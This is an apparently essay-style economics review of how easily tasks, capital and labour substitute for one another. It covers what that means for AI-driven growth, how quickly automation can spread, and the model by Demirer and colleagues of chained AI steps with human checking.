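Young (2025), cited by Jones and Tonetti, estimates an elasticity of substitution of 0.4 to 0.5 from data on American industries. Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman found a higher value, 1.25, by comparing countries, and Thomas Piketty found 1.3 to 1.6. Later work has given these two estimates less support. Even Trammell and Korinek, who take the prospect of explosive growth seriously, accept that capital and labour are not substitutes today.

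### From capital and labour to tasks

Jones and Tonetti justify their σ of 0.3 by treating the estimates of σ between capital and labour as an upper bound on σ between tasks. Suppose hotel wages rise. A hotel may cut back on what its staff do, for instance by changing towels every third day, and spend more on what buildings and machines provide, such as a bigger pool. The size of this response depends on σ between tasks. The hotel may also install check-in kiosks, which moves a task from people to machines. An estimate based only on capital per worker includes both responses, so it should be at least as high as σ between tasks.

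The distinction matters for AI because machines can't yet do the lagging tasks. When cognitive work becomes cheap, a hotel can offer guests more of it, but it can't install a machine to make the beds. Estimates that include the effect of kiosks therefore overstate how easily cheap cognitive work could make up for scarce physical work.

The argument gives an upper bound on how easily tasks replace one another on average. Some pairs could still replace one another more easily than the average, and cognitive and physical tasks might be one of them.

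### The income share of computers

Jones and Tonetti also note that the share of American business income that pays for computers rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%, even though firms now use far more computing power. If computing were a substitute for the other things firms buy, its share should have risen as it became cheaper.

The size of the fall gives a rough value for σ. When an input's price changes relative to the others, the ratio of spending on it to spending on them changes by the same factor raised to the power (1−σ). If the relative price of computing has fallen tenfold since 2000, a σ of 0.3 would have reduced computing's share from 4.3% to about 0.9%. A drop to 3.0% corresponds to a σ of about 0.84, or 0.92 if the price fell a hundredfold.

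On this reading, computing complements other inputs, but much less strongly than σ = 0.3 implies. However, computers also took over many tasks during those years, such as booking flights and checking spelling, and each new use raised their share of income. Without those new uses, the share would have fallen further, so σ between tasks is probably lower than 0.84.

The trend may look different if we include software. *Is Software Eating the World?* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2026) reports that software-related assets have taken a growing share of income. If firms have been spending less on machines and more on the programs that run on them, the falling share of computers is weaker evidence about computing as a whole.

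### Farms and cotton mills

When technology makes an industry more productive, its share of the economy can shrink or grow. Agriculture once accounted for most of the output of many countries, but machines and fertiliser made it far more productive, and it now makes up only 1–2% of American GDP. When spinning machines and power looms made cloth cheap in Britain, however, the textile industry's share of the economy grew. Barnett uses the two cases in his Epoch AI article to show why σ matters for AI, since remote work could shrink in importance as farming did or grow as textiles did.

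Barnett took his σ of 0.5 from studies of food and other goods, and he regards it as a pessimistic lower bound for remote and in-person work. A starving person can't make do with more housing or transport, but he expects remote and in-person work to be easier to trade off.

Neither case isolates σ. People spend a smaller share of their income on food as they get richer, even if its price stays the same, so some of the decline of farming came from rising incomes. British mills sold much of their cloth abroad, where it displaced cloth made by foreign spinners and weavers. Buyers can switch between two countries' cotton more easily than between cotton and bread. A country that adopted AI early might similarly gain by selling cognitive services to others, but the world as a whole has no one to export to.

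### Graduates and other workers

Apart from the pandemic, Barnett's main evidence for a σ above 1 is studies of skilled and unskilled workers. He reasons that remote work is more mental than physical, so jobs that need a degree can serve as a proxy for it. These studies usually measure how much graduates' pay advantage shrinks as graduates become more common. If a 10% rise in the ratio of graduates to other workers lowers graduates' relative pay by about 7%, σ is 10/7, or about 1.4. The commonly used value is 1.5.

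The same team has corrected this literature for bias twice and reached opposite conclusions. In *Skilled and Unskilled Labor Are Less Substitutable than Commonly Thought*, Havranek, Irsova and colleagues (2021) gathered 729 estimates of σ from 76 studies, averaging 1.9. They argued that researchers tend not to report implausibly low values and that errors in wage and employment data push estimates upward. Correcting for both gave a σ between 0.6 and 0.9 for the United States, which would make graduates and other workers complements.

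The journal version, *Publication and Attenuation Biases in Measuring Skill Substitution* (2024), puts the average σ at 4, with a lower bound of 2. Most studies estimate 1/σ, the effect on relative pay, and calculate σ from it. The 2024 version concludes that selective reporting exaggerates 1/σ by more than errors in the data reduce it. Correcting 1/σ from 0.67 to 0.25, for example, would raise σ from 1.5 to 4. Barnett relied on a version with 682 estimates that also suggested a value near 4.

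Even if 4 is right, it may be a poor guide to how easily tasks replace one another, for the same reason that estimates for capital and labour are only an upper bound. A graduate can wait tables, and someone without a degree can learn to keep a firm's accounts. When graduates become more common, some take jobs that other workers used to do, which raises the measured σ even if the restaurant needs just as many waiters as before. AI that can do only cognitive work cannot take the waiter's job. Education also matches the split between cognitive and physical work only loosely, because surgeons have degrees but work with their hands, and many call-centre workers have no degree but can work from home.

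### Remote work in 2020

The highest estimate comes from the pandemic. About a third of American workers switched to working from home within a few months, and real GDP fell by about 9% between the end of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020. Barnett notes that many economists had expected a larger drop, and that much of the drop may have come from the millions of people who stopped working altogether. He argues that GDP should have fallen further if in-person work were hard to replace.

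In the production function, a small fall in output implies a high σ. Suppose a tenth of workers were remote before the pandemic, this was the best proportion for the economy, and another three tenths of workers then switched to remote work. In-person work would fall to two thirds of its original level and remote work would quadruple. Output would fall by 27% at σ = 0.5, by 13% at σ = 2 and by 2% at σ = 13. Barnett fitted a function of this kind to American data from 2008 onward and got a σ of 12.9. He says the figure deserves "a huge grain of salt", because the model is fragile and covers only one country.

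Barnett gives another explanation for the same facts. Perhaps many people could have worked from home all along and went to the office only because it made them slightly more productive. In that case, an accountant who did the books at home in April 2020 was doing the same task as in March. Tilers, nurses and warehouse staff mostly kept going to work. The economy would then have coped because the physical tasks continued, and we could learn almost nothing from the episode about whether more accounting can make up for less nursing.

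He thinks the choice between the two explanations hardly matters, because a large share of remote tasks also implies a large gain from automating them. A larger share does raise the ceiling on output, but a σ above 1 removes the ceiling. If remote work accounts for 46% of costs, as Dingel and Neiman's wage figures suggest, then with σ = 0.3, making it free would raise output by only about 30% before workers and capital move.

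Barnett adds that GDP is an unreliable guide to 2020, because official statistics may have missed some of the loss in quality when services went online. If they did, output fell more than reported, and σ is lower than the GDP figures imply.

### Software and AI as capital

A few studies look at technologies closer to AI. In *On the elasticity of substitution between labor and ICT and IP capital*, Jerbashian separates computers, communications equipment and intellectual property (mostly software and research) from traditional capital such as buildings and vehicles. Digital and intellectual property capital together substitute for labour in a panel of European countries, while traditional capital complements it. In a working version of the paper, Jerbashian calculates that σ between labour and capital as a whole exceeded 1, rising from 1996 to 2008 and falling afterwards.

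That is hard to reconcile with the falling share of computers in the United States, though the two sets of figures cover different assets and places. It doesn't contradict Jones and Tonetti's value of 0.3. In their model, σ between capital and labour can be well above σ between tasks if firms keep automating tasks, as European firms may have done with software.

The most direct estimate for AI comes from Luduvice and Pinheiro (2026), in *AI-Augmented Capital-Skill Complementarity*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland working paper. They treated AI as a separate kind of capital, measured by the chips that train and run AI models. After adjusting for quality, they found that the price of these chips fell 97% between 2013 and 2024, and that the American stock grew from $15 billion in 2018 to $625 billion in 2024, in 2019 dollars. They estimated σ between this capital and a bundle of skilled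 workers and ordinary equipment at about 0.89.

A σ of 0.89 makes AI just barely a complement to skilled work. With a third of costs automated, the ceiling formula lets output rise at most 27-fold at σ = 0.89, compared with 1.19-fold at σ = 0.3. The estimate also relies heavily on a short, unusual period in which AI had a weight of only about 2.4% in production, and some of the chips were being used to train new models rather than to do people's work. It also measures σ between AI and the skilled workers whose tasks it might take over, but the ceiling depends on σ between those tasks and the ones that stay with people.

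Better estimates of σ may come from tracking AI's share of income as its cost falls, which Bontadini and colleagues propose as indirect evidence. They also give three reasons for caution. A few companies at the frontier account for most AI investment, so national figures largely reflect how those companies operate. Many firms rent AI through cloud services, and national accounts often record the fees as a running expense instead of capital. Firms also need years to reorganise their work around a new technology, so early figures understate the eventual response.

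### Why σ may rise with time

When a firm has had time to change its products and methods, it can usually get by with less of whatever is scarce. Customers can also move to other firms, and this is why Oberfield and Raval's estimate is higher for manufacturing as a whole than for a single factory. When wages rise, factories that use a lot of labour have to raise their prices by more, and some of their customers leave for factories that use more machinery. In the simplest version of their model,

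σ for the sector = (1 − χ) × σ within factories + χ × ε

ε measures how readily customers switch between factories' products, and χ (chi) measures how much the factories differ in their use of machinery, from 0 if they are all alike to 1 if some use only machines and others only people. If σ within factories is 0.4, ε is 3 and χ is 0.07, then σ for the sector is 0.58. About a third of that comes from customers switching, roughly the proportion Oberfield and Raval found.

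As χ approaches 1, σ within factories stops affecting the economy's σ. If AI companies made some products from start to finish, such as games and illustrated books, while hospitals and restaurants still needed people, the economy's σ would depend on how willing people were to buy more games and less care. Hendrik Houthakker showed in 1955 that even if every firm follows a fixed recipe, so that σ is zero within each one, the economy can behave as if σ were 1, provided that firms' productivity varies in a particular way.

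Firms can also redesign what they make. A builder who can't find enough bricklayers might order walls from a factory, where machines do more of the work. Oberfield and Raval calculated that if technology itself responds to wages, σ for manufacturing lies between their main estimate and 1. In their framework, redesign therefore brings σ closer to 1 but not above it.

The effect of new products is less clear. Trammell and Korinek describe a standard model of growth in which new products are substitutes for old ones. People keep buying each old product, as some still buy sailboats and horses, but spend an ever smaller share of their money on it. Cheap AI could in this way shift spending towards products that need little human work. Jones and Tonetti leave new tasks out of their model because, if tasks are complements, adding one can lower output by creating another weak link. They report that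 a version in which people value a greater variety of goods gave many of the same predictions.

History only partly supports the idea that everything becomes replaceable with time. Farming has been shrinking as a share of American GDP for well over a century, and computers have been losing share for 25 years, long enough for firms to have redesigned much of their work. Oberfield and Raval found that σ for manufacturing fell slightly between 1972 and 2007.

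### From small changes to thousandfold ones

Every estimate above assumes, at least for convenience, that σ stays the same however abundant one input becomes. Most also come from modest changes, such as the difference in wages between two American cities. By Hulten's theorem, σ hardly matters for changes of that size. If a group of tasks makes up a third of costs and its quantity rises by 10%, output rises by 3.1% at σ = 0.5 and by 3.3% at σ = 1.5. If the quantity rises a thousandfold, output rises by a factor of 1.5 at σ = 0.5 and by a factor of 64 at σ = 1.5. An error in σ could therefore have too little effect to notice in the data but a very large effect on a forecast.

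The true σ could also change over time. Trammell and Korinek give an example in which it jumps. Machines and labour combine with σ equal to 1, but people can also build, at a fixed cost, a robot that does everything a person can. While capital is scarce, wages are too low for robots to be worth building. As capital accumulates, wages rise until robots are worth their price. If capital earns a third of income, this happens when capital per worker reaches half the cost of a robot, or $500,000 if a robot costs $1 million. From then on, people and robots are perfect substitutes, and growth speeds up. An estimate of σ from all the data before the turning point would have been 1, with no sign of the coming change.

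σ could just as easily fall. AI that plans a building site well might reduce waiting, mistakes and wasted trips enough to cut the workers' hours by a fifth. While those savings were being made, planning would appear to replace labour quite easily. Once the waste was gone, even perfect planning would save no more hours, and σ between planning and building would drop towards zero. A study of the early years of AI could therefore overestimate σ.

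### Cognitive against physical work

The factory-level estimates for capital and labour, at 0.3 to 0.5, are probably the best guide to the years just after AI took over most cognitive work. They are based on a credible method and many observations, and they leave out customers switching between firms, which takes time. Because they include the effect of tasks moving from people to machines, σ between tasks could be lower still. Their main weakness is that they come from factories, whereas most lagging work would be in places like hospitals, homes and building sites.

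Over a decade or more, as spending moves between products and firms redesign their work, an elasticity of 0.5 to 0.9 seems more likely. This range includes Oberfield and Raval's estimate for all of manufacturing and the rough value implied by computers' share of income. The estimate for AI hardware is also near the top of the range, though it may reflect chips more than tasks.

Values of σ above 1 come mainly from cases that don't show one task replacing another. In these cases, workers changed jobs, firms handed tasks to software, British mills sold their cloth abroad, or office staff did the same work at home. Automating the physical tasks too would likewise raise σ between capital and labour, but people would then no longer be the bottleneck. While those tasks stay human, a σ above 1 would require buyers to switch readily from products that need people to products that don't. Nobody has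 yet measured how readily buyers would switch, and few seem likely to want to switch away from nursing or plumbing.

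## What changes when many tasks are automated at once

The ceiling on output depends on which tasks machines take over, not on when. Two economies that hand half of their tasks to equally cheap machines end up with the same output, even if one takes a century and the other a year. How much of the rise comes at once depends on the speed of the handover. It also depends on what AI costs when firms start to use it, because a firm that switches as soon as AI matches the cost of a worker saves nothing at first.

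### Switching at equal cost

Suppose a clerk costs $5 an invoice, and a program that does the same job costs $20 an invoice but gets 10% cheaper every year. A sensible firm keeps the clerk until the program also costs $5, about 13 years later. The firm saves nothing on the day it switches, 50 cents an invoice one year after the switch, and $3.26 an invoice ten years after it.

Jones and Tonetti prove the same result for a whole economy in their Proposition 3. They measure total factor productivity, whose growth is the part of output growth that extra labour and capital do not explain. When a task moves from people to machines, productivity rises by the cost saved as a share of output. Firms switch when labour and machines cost the same, so switching saves nothing at that moment, even if many tasks switch on the same day.

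The gain comes later, because machines improve faster than people and now do more of the work. How much growth is due to automation therefore depends on whether we count these later gains. Jones and Tonetti compare this to asking how much growth is due to new firms. New firms account for very little growth if we count only their first year, but almost all of it if we include the later growth of firms like Apple and Google.

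Their proof requires costs to change smoothly, but costs can drop suddenly. If a program gets a fifth of its invoices wrong, a firm may not want it at any price. A later version might get nearly all of them right for 50 cents each, saving the firm $4.50 an invoice from the day it comes out. Restrepo (2023), in *Automation*, calls the gain from such savings the productivity effect. Jones and Tonetti also allow for an initial jump in productivity when automation is not smooth, though they treat it as a side issue.

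The size of the jump depends on how cheap AI is at that moment. Take an economy that uses only labour, in which AI becomes able to do half of all tasks and the displaced workers move to the other half. Making and running the AI also takes some labour. If it takes a fraction c of the labour that the AI replaces, output rises by the factor

1 / (½ + ½·c^(1−σ))^(1/(1−σ))

For example, if c is 0.1 and σ is 0.5, the square root of c is 0.316, the average of that and 1 is 0.658, and its square is 0.433. Output rises by a factor of 1/0.433, or about 2.3.

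| Cost of AI, relative to the labour it replaces | Output, σ = 0.3 | Output, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| Half | 1.36 | 1.37 |
| A tenth | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| A hundredth | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| Free | 2.7 | 4.0 |

The value of σ hardly matters until AI costs much less than half what people cost. The same factors apply to an economy with buildings and machines in which AI takes over tasks that make up half of labour costs, once investors have had time to build more of them.

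Output still reaches 2.3 times its starting level if every firm switches when AI costs the same as labour and AI then falls to a tenth of the cost of labour. How fast output grows along the way depends on how fast AI gets cheaper. Jones and Tonetti estimate that American machines have improved about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people since 1950. At that pace, AI would take 64 years to become that cheap, adding 1.3 percentage points a year to growth. If the cost of AI fell 10% a year relative to wages, it would take 22 years and add 3.9 points a year. If it halved every year, it would take just over three years, with output growing 29% a year. Proposition 3 therefore rules out a jump on the day of the switch, but not very fast growth soon afterwards.

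### Freeing many tasks together

When tasks are complements, automating many of them together raises output by more than the compounded gains from automating each one alone. Suppose that σ is 0.5 and workers stay in their original tasks. By the ceiling formula, output rises to 1.11 times its original level if machines make a tenth of all tasks free, and to 10 times if they make nine tenths free. If each tenth raised output by the same proportion as the first, automating nine tenths would raise it to only 1.11^9, or about 2.6 times its original level.

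| Tenths of tasks freed | Output | Added by the latest tenth | Share of spending on that tenth just before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.11 | 0.11 | 10% |
| 3 | 1.43 | 0.18 | 12.5% |
| 5 | 2.0 | 0.33 | 17% |
| 7 | 3.3 | 0.83 | 25% |
| 8 | 5.0 | 1.7 | 33% |
| 9 | 10.0 | 5.0 | 50% |

The last column shows why. Once eight tenths of the tasks are free, all spending is split equally between the remaining two tenths. Making one of them free then doubles output, even though it was only a tenth of the economy at the start. This ninth step accounts for more than half of the total gain. At σ = 0.3 the later steps matter less, but automating nine tenths together still multiplies output by 2.7, compared with 1.5 if each of the nine steps raised output by the same proportion as the first.

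If workers move to the remaining tasks, the pattern is stronger. At σ = 0.5, automating the first tenth of tasks raises output to 1.23 times its original level, automating eight tenths raises it to 25 times, and nine tenths to 100 times. An economist who extrapolated from the effect of automating the first few tasks would badly underestimate the effect of automating the rest.

These figures assume that machines do the work for free. If AI instead costs a tenth as much as the labour it replaces, and workers move to the remaining tasks, automating nine tenths of tasks raises output to 6.8 times its original level at σ = 0.5. It would reach 3.6 times that level if all nine steps raised output by the same proportion as the first. The ninth step brings only a third of the total gain. Because firms keep spending on the automated tasks, the last human tasks hold back output less than they would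 if AI were free.

Automating the same tasks one at a time over fifty years would lead to the same output as automating them together, but most of the gain would come only with the last few. Jones argues that growth will speed up only after the vast majority of weak links have gone. If machines took over nearly all the tasks within a few years, the small early gains and the large late ones would arrive close together. The total rise in output would still depend mostly on how many tasks stayed human.

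Jones also tells audiences that making 17 of 20 links infinitely strong can have modest effects. If the links have equal costs, the formula implies that output rises to 1.23 times its original level at σ = 0.1, 2.3 times at σ = 0.3 and 6.7 times at σ = 0.5, even if no worker moves to another link. So the effects are modest only if σ is very low and displaced workers stay idle.

### American automation since 1950

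American firms have already automated most of their tasks, but slowly. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did 33% of the tasks in US private business in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. The share left to people fell from 67% to 19%, which means firms automated about 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year. Over the same period, income per person kept growing at about 2% a year.

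It might seem that automation had little effect, but Jones and Tonetti conclude the opposite. They split productivity growth into a baseline, which applies to all tasks, and a boost from machines:

productivity growth = baseline + capital's share of income × (how much faster machines improve than people)

The baseline includes people getting better at their tasks and other sources of growth, such as better products. The researchers estimate it at −0.1% a year or less, which they find plausible because a college graduate without a computer is probably not much better at inverting matrices or writing essays today than a graduate in 1950. Capital's share has averaged 0.35, so the boost from machines is about 1.3% a year (0.35 × 3.6), which accounts for all of the 1.2% annual growth in productivity.

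To measure what automation contributed, one exercise holds it at its 1950 level. Machines improve as they did in reality, but firms can use them only for the tasks that machines already did that year. Those tasks become cheap, so firms spend a shrinking share of their money on them. By 2023, capital's share of income is close to zero instead of the actual 42%, and hardly any of the economy benefits from better machines. Productivity growth is at least 87% lower than it actually was.

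Jones and Tonetti ran the same exercise on other sectors. Freezing automation in 1987 would have eliminated 57% of productivity growth in car making and 50% in both retail and software. Farming would have lost 28% if its automation had stopped in 1950. The 1987 figures are lower mainly because a later freeze leaves less time for lost growth to build up. Farming loses less because capital earns about two thirds of its income, so the freeze does not push capital's share as close to zero.

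Steady growth and heavy automation are therefore compatible. Jones suggests that inventions such as electricity and the internet may have kept growth from slowing. Tasks moved to machines a few at a time, and the machines then improved gradually. To take over half of the remaining 19% of tasks in five years, AI would have to automate nearly 14% of the tasks still left each year, about eight times the past rate.

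The computer industry is the closest thing to a test of faster automation. Between 1987 and 2017, it automated 4.2% of its remaining tasks a year, and its productivity grew 12.8% a year. But up to 9 points of that growth were part of the baseline, and freezing automation would have reduced the industry's growth by only about 20%. This is therefore weak evidence that automation caused the industry's fast growth.

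### Doubts about the measurement

Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate the shares of automated tasks. They asked it to list 100 to 150 essential tasks in each sector, then to estimate what percentage of each task machines did in each decade, and they averaged the answers. They had considered hiring research assistants to read the historical literature, but thought the job would be too large to do consistently. In the January 2026 version of their paper, they warn that this measurement is the "weak link" in their results.

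The results depend heavily on ChatGPT's estimate of the speed of automation, because the boost from machines is whatever remains after subtracting a baseline that depends on that speed. If the true speed was half of ChatGPT's estimate, the advantage of machines over people falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and almost all productivity growth comes from the baseline. The March version has no standard errors, but the authors plan to repeat the exercise many times to see how much the answers vary. Their January slides mention Google's Gemini as a second source, but it may make the same mistakes as ChatGPT because the two models learned from much of the same text.

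The instructions they gave ChatGPT required every task to exist both in 1950 and today, so the list leaves out newer work such as maintaining servers. If people do a larger share of the newer tasks than of the older ones, the list overstates how far automation has gone. The printed instructions for car making also include a request to consider what fraction of farms have automated each task, apparently left over from the version for agriculture.

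Jones and Tonetti also assume that the tasks firms automated next used at least as much labour as the average remaining task. They base this on Moravec's observation, since the tasks that people find hard also tend to take the most labour. If the newly automated tasks used little labour, automation contributed less than they estimate. For the frozen economy, they also assume that engineers would have improved machines just as quickly if firms could never have used them for new tasks. Engineers would probably have concentrated on something else, such as helping people work faster, so the true loss might have been smaller.

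The result also depends on σ. Freezing automation removes 57% of productivity growth at σ = 0.1, 87% at 0.3 and 134% at 0.5. The 134% loss means that productivity would have fallen by 0.9% a year. People and products are unlikely to have got worse at that rate for seven decades, so either σ between tasks is below 0.5 or firms automated more slowly than ChatGPT estimated. At σ = 0.5, an automation rate of about 1.2% a year instead of 1.7% would bring the decline to zero.

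The estimate of how much past productivity growth depended on automation has also changed between presentations. In the January version, essentially all of that growth would have disappeared without automation, and in March the figure was 87%. Balsinde's summary of the February talk attributes around half of past growth to automation. All three estimates imply that automation mattered a great deal, but none is precise enough to calibrate a forecast.

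Even if the historical data were exact, they might not apply to AI. Bayesian Investor points out that the data end between 2017 and 2023, depending on the sector, before general-purpose AI could have had much effect. Earlier machines each did a narrow range of tasks, while what an AI system learns on one task can help it with others. If that argument is right, many tasks could become automatable at once, which did not happen in the period the data cover.

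### What would spread the change over time

Even if AI became able to do half of all tasks in the same month, firms would probably not hand them over together.

One limit is computing capacity. Suppose there are only enough chips for AI to do as much work as 10% of the workforce. AI would do part of the work it is capable of, and people would do everything else. Output would rise by 10% whatever the value of σ, because the chips would act as extra workers. Firms would bid up the price of AI until it cost about as much as the people it replaced, so they would save almost nothing by using it, and the owners of the chips would receive the gain.

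Output doubles once AI can do as much work as the entire original workforce. After that, the tasks that only people can do start to limit output. If AI capacity starts at 1% of the workforce and doubles every year, output is 8% higher after three years and doubles in a little under seven. Most of the growth comes late, because output rises by a third in the single year when capacity goes from half of the workforce to all of it.

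AI also costs more for some tasks than for others. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) models how much labour AI can replace and finds that this depends on how complex the task is, how accurate the work has to be and how accurate the model is. In one example, which involves sorting items into 500 categories, 10% more training replaces about 5% more labour for a small system but only about 1% more for a medium-sized one. Some tasks may therefore stay expensive to automate long after others have become cheap.

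Suppose that, among the tasks AI can do, the most expensive costs a thousand times as much to automate as the cheapest, and the others are spread evenly between them on a logarithmic scale. If costs halve every year relative to wages, the last task becomes worth automating ten years after the first. Each firm switches when AI costs the same as workers, so output doesn't jump at the moment of switching. But by the tenth year the earliest tasks are almost free. If AI can do half of all tasks and workers move to the rest, output reaches 2.4 times its original level at σ = 0.5 and 2.1 times at σ = 0.3, or average growth of 7.5% to 9% a year for a decade.

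Investment may narrow the gap between the tasks machines do well and those they do badly. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models machines that get better at a task as they collect data on it. When tasks are complements, more capital goes to the tasks that are short of data, because those tasks limit output. When tasks are substitutes, capital can instead go to the tasks machines already do well, and automation may stay confined to a few tasks.

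AI may also be able to do a task years before it can do it reliably. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, based on how long the task takes a person. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), this length has doubled every 196 days since 2019 and every 131 days since 2023, but a 50% success rate is too low for work such as payroll.

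A model that completes half of all eight-hour tasks would complete 99% of tasks only if they took about seven minutes or less, assuming it is equally likely to fail in every minute. The length of task it can complete with the same reliability would have to double about six more times for it to complete 99% of eight-hour tasks, which would take 2.2 years at the faster rate and 3.3 years at the slower one. Firms can accept more errors in advertising copy than in drug doses, so they would adopt the same model for the copy well before the doses.

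This delay would make the eventual jump larger. If AI cost as much as people when it first completed half of the tasks, and its cost then halved every year, it would cost about a fifth as much 2.2 years later. If firms then handed those tasks over to AI all at once, output would rise to between 1.8 and 1.9 times its original level.

Firms could automate some tasks before AI is reliable enough to work unchecked by paying people to check its work. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) lists checking, quality assurance, liability and integration as costs that create a gap between the work AI can do and the work it replaces. If AI costs a tenth of the labour it replaces and checking costs another fifth, automating half of all tasks raises output to 1.7 times its original level at σ = 0.5. When the AI no longer needs checking, output rises to 2.3 times its original level. Checking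 therefore brings part of the gain forward and makes the later jump smaller.

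## Human steps left inside an automated process

Human checks add to a firm's costs partly because they interrupt automated work. Most work happens in sequence, although calculations for the whole economy treat tasks as an unordered list. An insurer opens a claim, looks up the policy, inspects the damage, sets a payment and writes to the customer. If a person has to inspect the damage, AI can do the steps before and after, but it has to hand the claim over and take it back. The insurer's saving therefore depends on how much work the person does and where it falls in the sequence.

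*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) builds a model of a single firm around this idea. In the model, a step is a task with a fixed place in the order. The firm needs every step to make one unit of output, as in a recipe with σ = 0.

### Chains of steps

A person can do a step by hand, or AI can do it and a person can check the result. When AI can do several steps in a row, it can use each result in the next step, and a person checks only the final result. Demirer and colleagues call this an AI chain. In their example, a data scientist defines a business question, fetches the data, builds the analysis, drafts a report and presents it. If AI does the middle three steps as a chain, she has to check only the report.

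A chain needs fewer checks but fails more often, because every step has to go right. Write t for the time it takes to prompt the AI and check the last step, and q₁, q₂ and so on for the chances that AI gets each step right. The expected human time for the chain is then

t / (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)

If an AI gets each of three steps right 90% of the time, the whole chain works 73% of the time, so the worker needs 1.37 attempts on average. At half an hour of her time per attempt, the chain takes her 41 minutes. Checking each step separately, also at half an hour per attempt, would take her 100 minutes. These figures leave out the cost of running the AI and hold only if she always notices a failure.

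### One human step in ten

Suppose a process has ten steps. A person needs five hours to do each step by hand, or one hour to prompt AI and check its attempt. Demirer and colleagues used this five-to-one ratio in the February version of their paper. One unit of output takes 50 hours by hand. AI then learns to do nine of the steps perfectly but cannot do the other at all.

If a person must do the sixth of ten steps, AI does the first five and the person spends an hour checking them. The person then does the sixth step in five hours, AI does the last four, and another check takes an hour, for a total of seven hours. If the human step comes last, the person checks once and works for five hours, for a total of six. If AI can do all ten steps, only one hour of checking remains.

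The table gives the hours of human work per unit, with the firm choosing the cheapest places to check.

| AI's success rate on the steps it can do | Human step in the middle | Human step at the end | No human step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7.0 | 6.0 | 1.0 |
| 95% | 7.5 | 6.6 | 1.7 |
| 90% | 8.2 | 7.6 | 2.9 |
| 80% | 10.5 | 10.5 | 6.1 |

Moving the human step from the middle to the end saves at most an hour. It saves nothing when AI succeeds only 80% of the time, because long chains of AI steps then fail so often that the firm would check the work halfway through anyway.

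Removing the last human step matters far more. With perfect AI, automating the first nine steps raises output per hour of human work about sevenfold, from one unit per 50 hours to one per 7 hours. Automating the tenth raises it sevenfold again. If the AI succeeds 90% of the time, automating the tenth step still nearly triples output per hour of human work, but at 80% it adds only about 70%.

The remaining hour of checking then becomes the bottleneck. If better tools cut each check from an hour to six minutes, the process with a human step in the middle would take 5.2 hours instead of 7, making it about a third faster. The process without one would take six minutes instead of an hour, making it ten times as fast.

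These gains arrive suddenly only if AI jumps from useless to reliable at the sixth step. If its success rate rises gradually from zero, the firm starts using it at one in seven, when seven one-hour attempts cost as much as the old arrangement. At first the firm saves nothing, like the one that replaced its invoice clerk at equal cost. At a success rate of 50%, the unit takes two hours, and at 100% it takes one.

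One check may not be enough for a long chain of steps. A lawyer who receives a finished contract, for example, may also need to look at the research behind it. Demirer and colleagues note that their mechanism would still hold if each step in the chain added some work, as long as it added less than doing that step separately. If each additional step adds 18 minutes to the check, the process takes 9.1 hours with a human step in the middle and 3.7 hours without one. Removing the human step then raises output 2.5-fold rather than sevenfold.

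### Neighbouring steps

Chains can include steps that a person does better. A numerical example by Demirer and colleagues has three consecutive steps. The first takes 25 units of time by hand. AI almost always gets it right, but checking it separately also takes 25. The second takes 6 units by hand but nearly 12 with AI, which succeeds on only 30% of attempts and has to be prompted and checked until it does. The third is easy for AI and takes only 4 units to check. If each step goes to whoever does it faster, the total is 35.4. If AI does all three and the worker checks only the last, she needs about four attempts, but the total falls to 15.6.

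Reordering the same steps can also change a firm's costs. In another example, the firm has two steps that AI does fairly well and two that it does badly. If the good and bad steps alternate, the firm uses no AI, because checking each good step separately costs more than doing it by hand. If the two good steps are next to each other, one check covers both and the cost falls from 28 to about 24.

When every check takes one hour and no step takes less than an hour by hand, an index gives the approximate cost of the best arrangement. With tᵢ for the hours that step i takes by hand, the index is

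Σ (1−qᵢ) × min(tᵢ, 1/qᵢ) + Σ qᵢ − Σ qᵢ₋₁ × qᵢ

Only the last sum, which runs over neighbouring pairs, depends on the order. In the ten-step process with perfect AI and one human step, the first sum is 5, the second is 9, and the last is 7 if the human step is in the middle or 8 if it is at the end. The index is then 7 or 6 respectively, the same as the exact answer. With less reliable AI the index is only approximate, but Demirer and colleagues prove that it lies between a quarter of the lowest possible cost and one and a quarter times that cost.

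As AI improves, the best way to divide work between people and AI changes at certain thresholds. Demirer and colleagues give an example with one hard step and one easy step, in which AI quality runs from 0 to 1. Below 0.5, the firm uses no AI and the cost is 14. Between 0.5 and 0.92, AI does the easy step and the cost falls to about 10.3. Above 0.92, AI does both steps in a chain, and the cost falls to 4 as quality approaches 1. More than 60% of the total saving comes from the last 8% of the scale. They compare this pattern to steam engines, electricity and computers, which added little until firms reorganised their work around them.

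They also looked for these patterns in how people use AI today. They combined the O*NET list of American work tasks with Anthropic's data on how people use its chatbot Claude, and asked a language model to put each occupation's tasks in order. AI carries out about 13% of the tasks. These tasks come in runs of 1.45 on average, longer than in any of the random arrangements they compared. AI is also 4 to 6 percentage points more likely to carry out a task if it carries out the one next to it, after adjusting for differences between groups of occupations or kinds of work.

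The evidence that scattered steps hold back automation is weaker. One test used 525 groups of business processes for which practitioners had written down the order of the steps. AI did a smaller share of the steps in groups where the AI-suitable steps were more scattered. Among occupations, where a language model supplied the order of the steps, the October version of the paper reports no clear effect, although the February version had reported one. Demirer and colleagues stress that all these results are correlations. We also can't learn much about nearly complete automation from chains of only 1.45 steps.

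### Handing work between people

If the sixth step needs a specialist, someone has to brief her and she has to explain her decision afterwards. If the briefing and the explanation each take an hour, the ten-step process takes nine hours instead of seven, and removing the human step raises output ninefold.

In Demirer and colleagues' model, firms can redesign jobs, but handing work from one person to another is costly. A worker's hourly pay rises with all the skills her job needs, even though she uses only some of them at any moment. For example, a university pays a professor her full rate while she wipes the board, because finding someone else mid-lecture would cost more. Work is easier to hand over at some points, such as when a design is finished or a specification is signed. At other points, the next person has to reconstruct what the last one was thinking.

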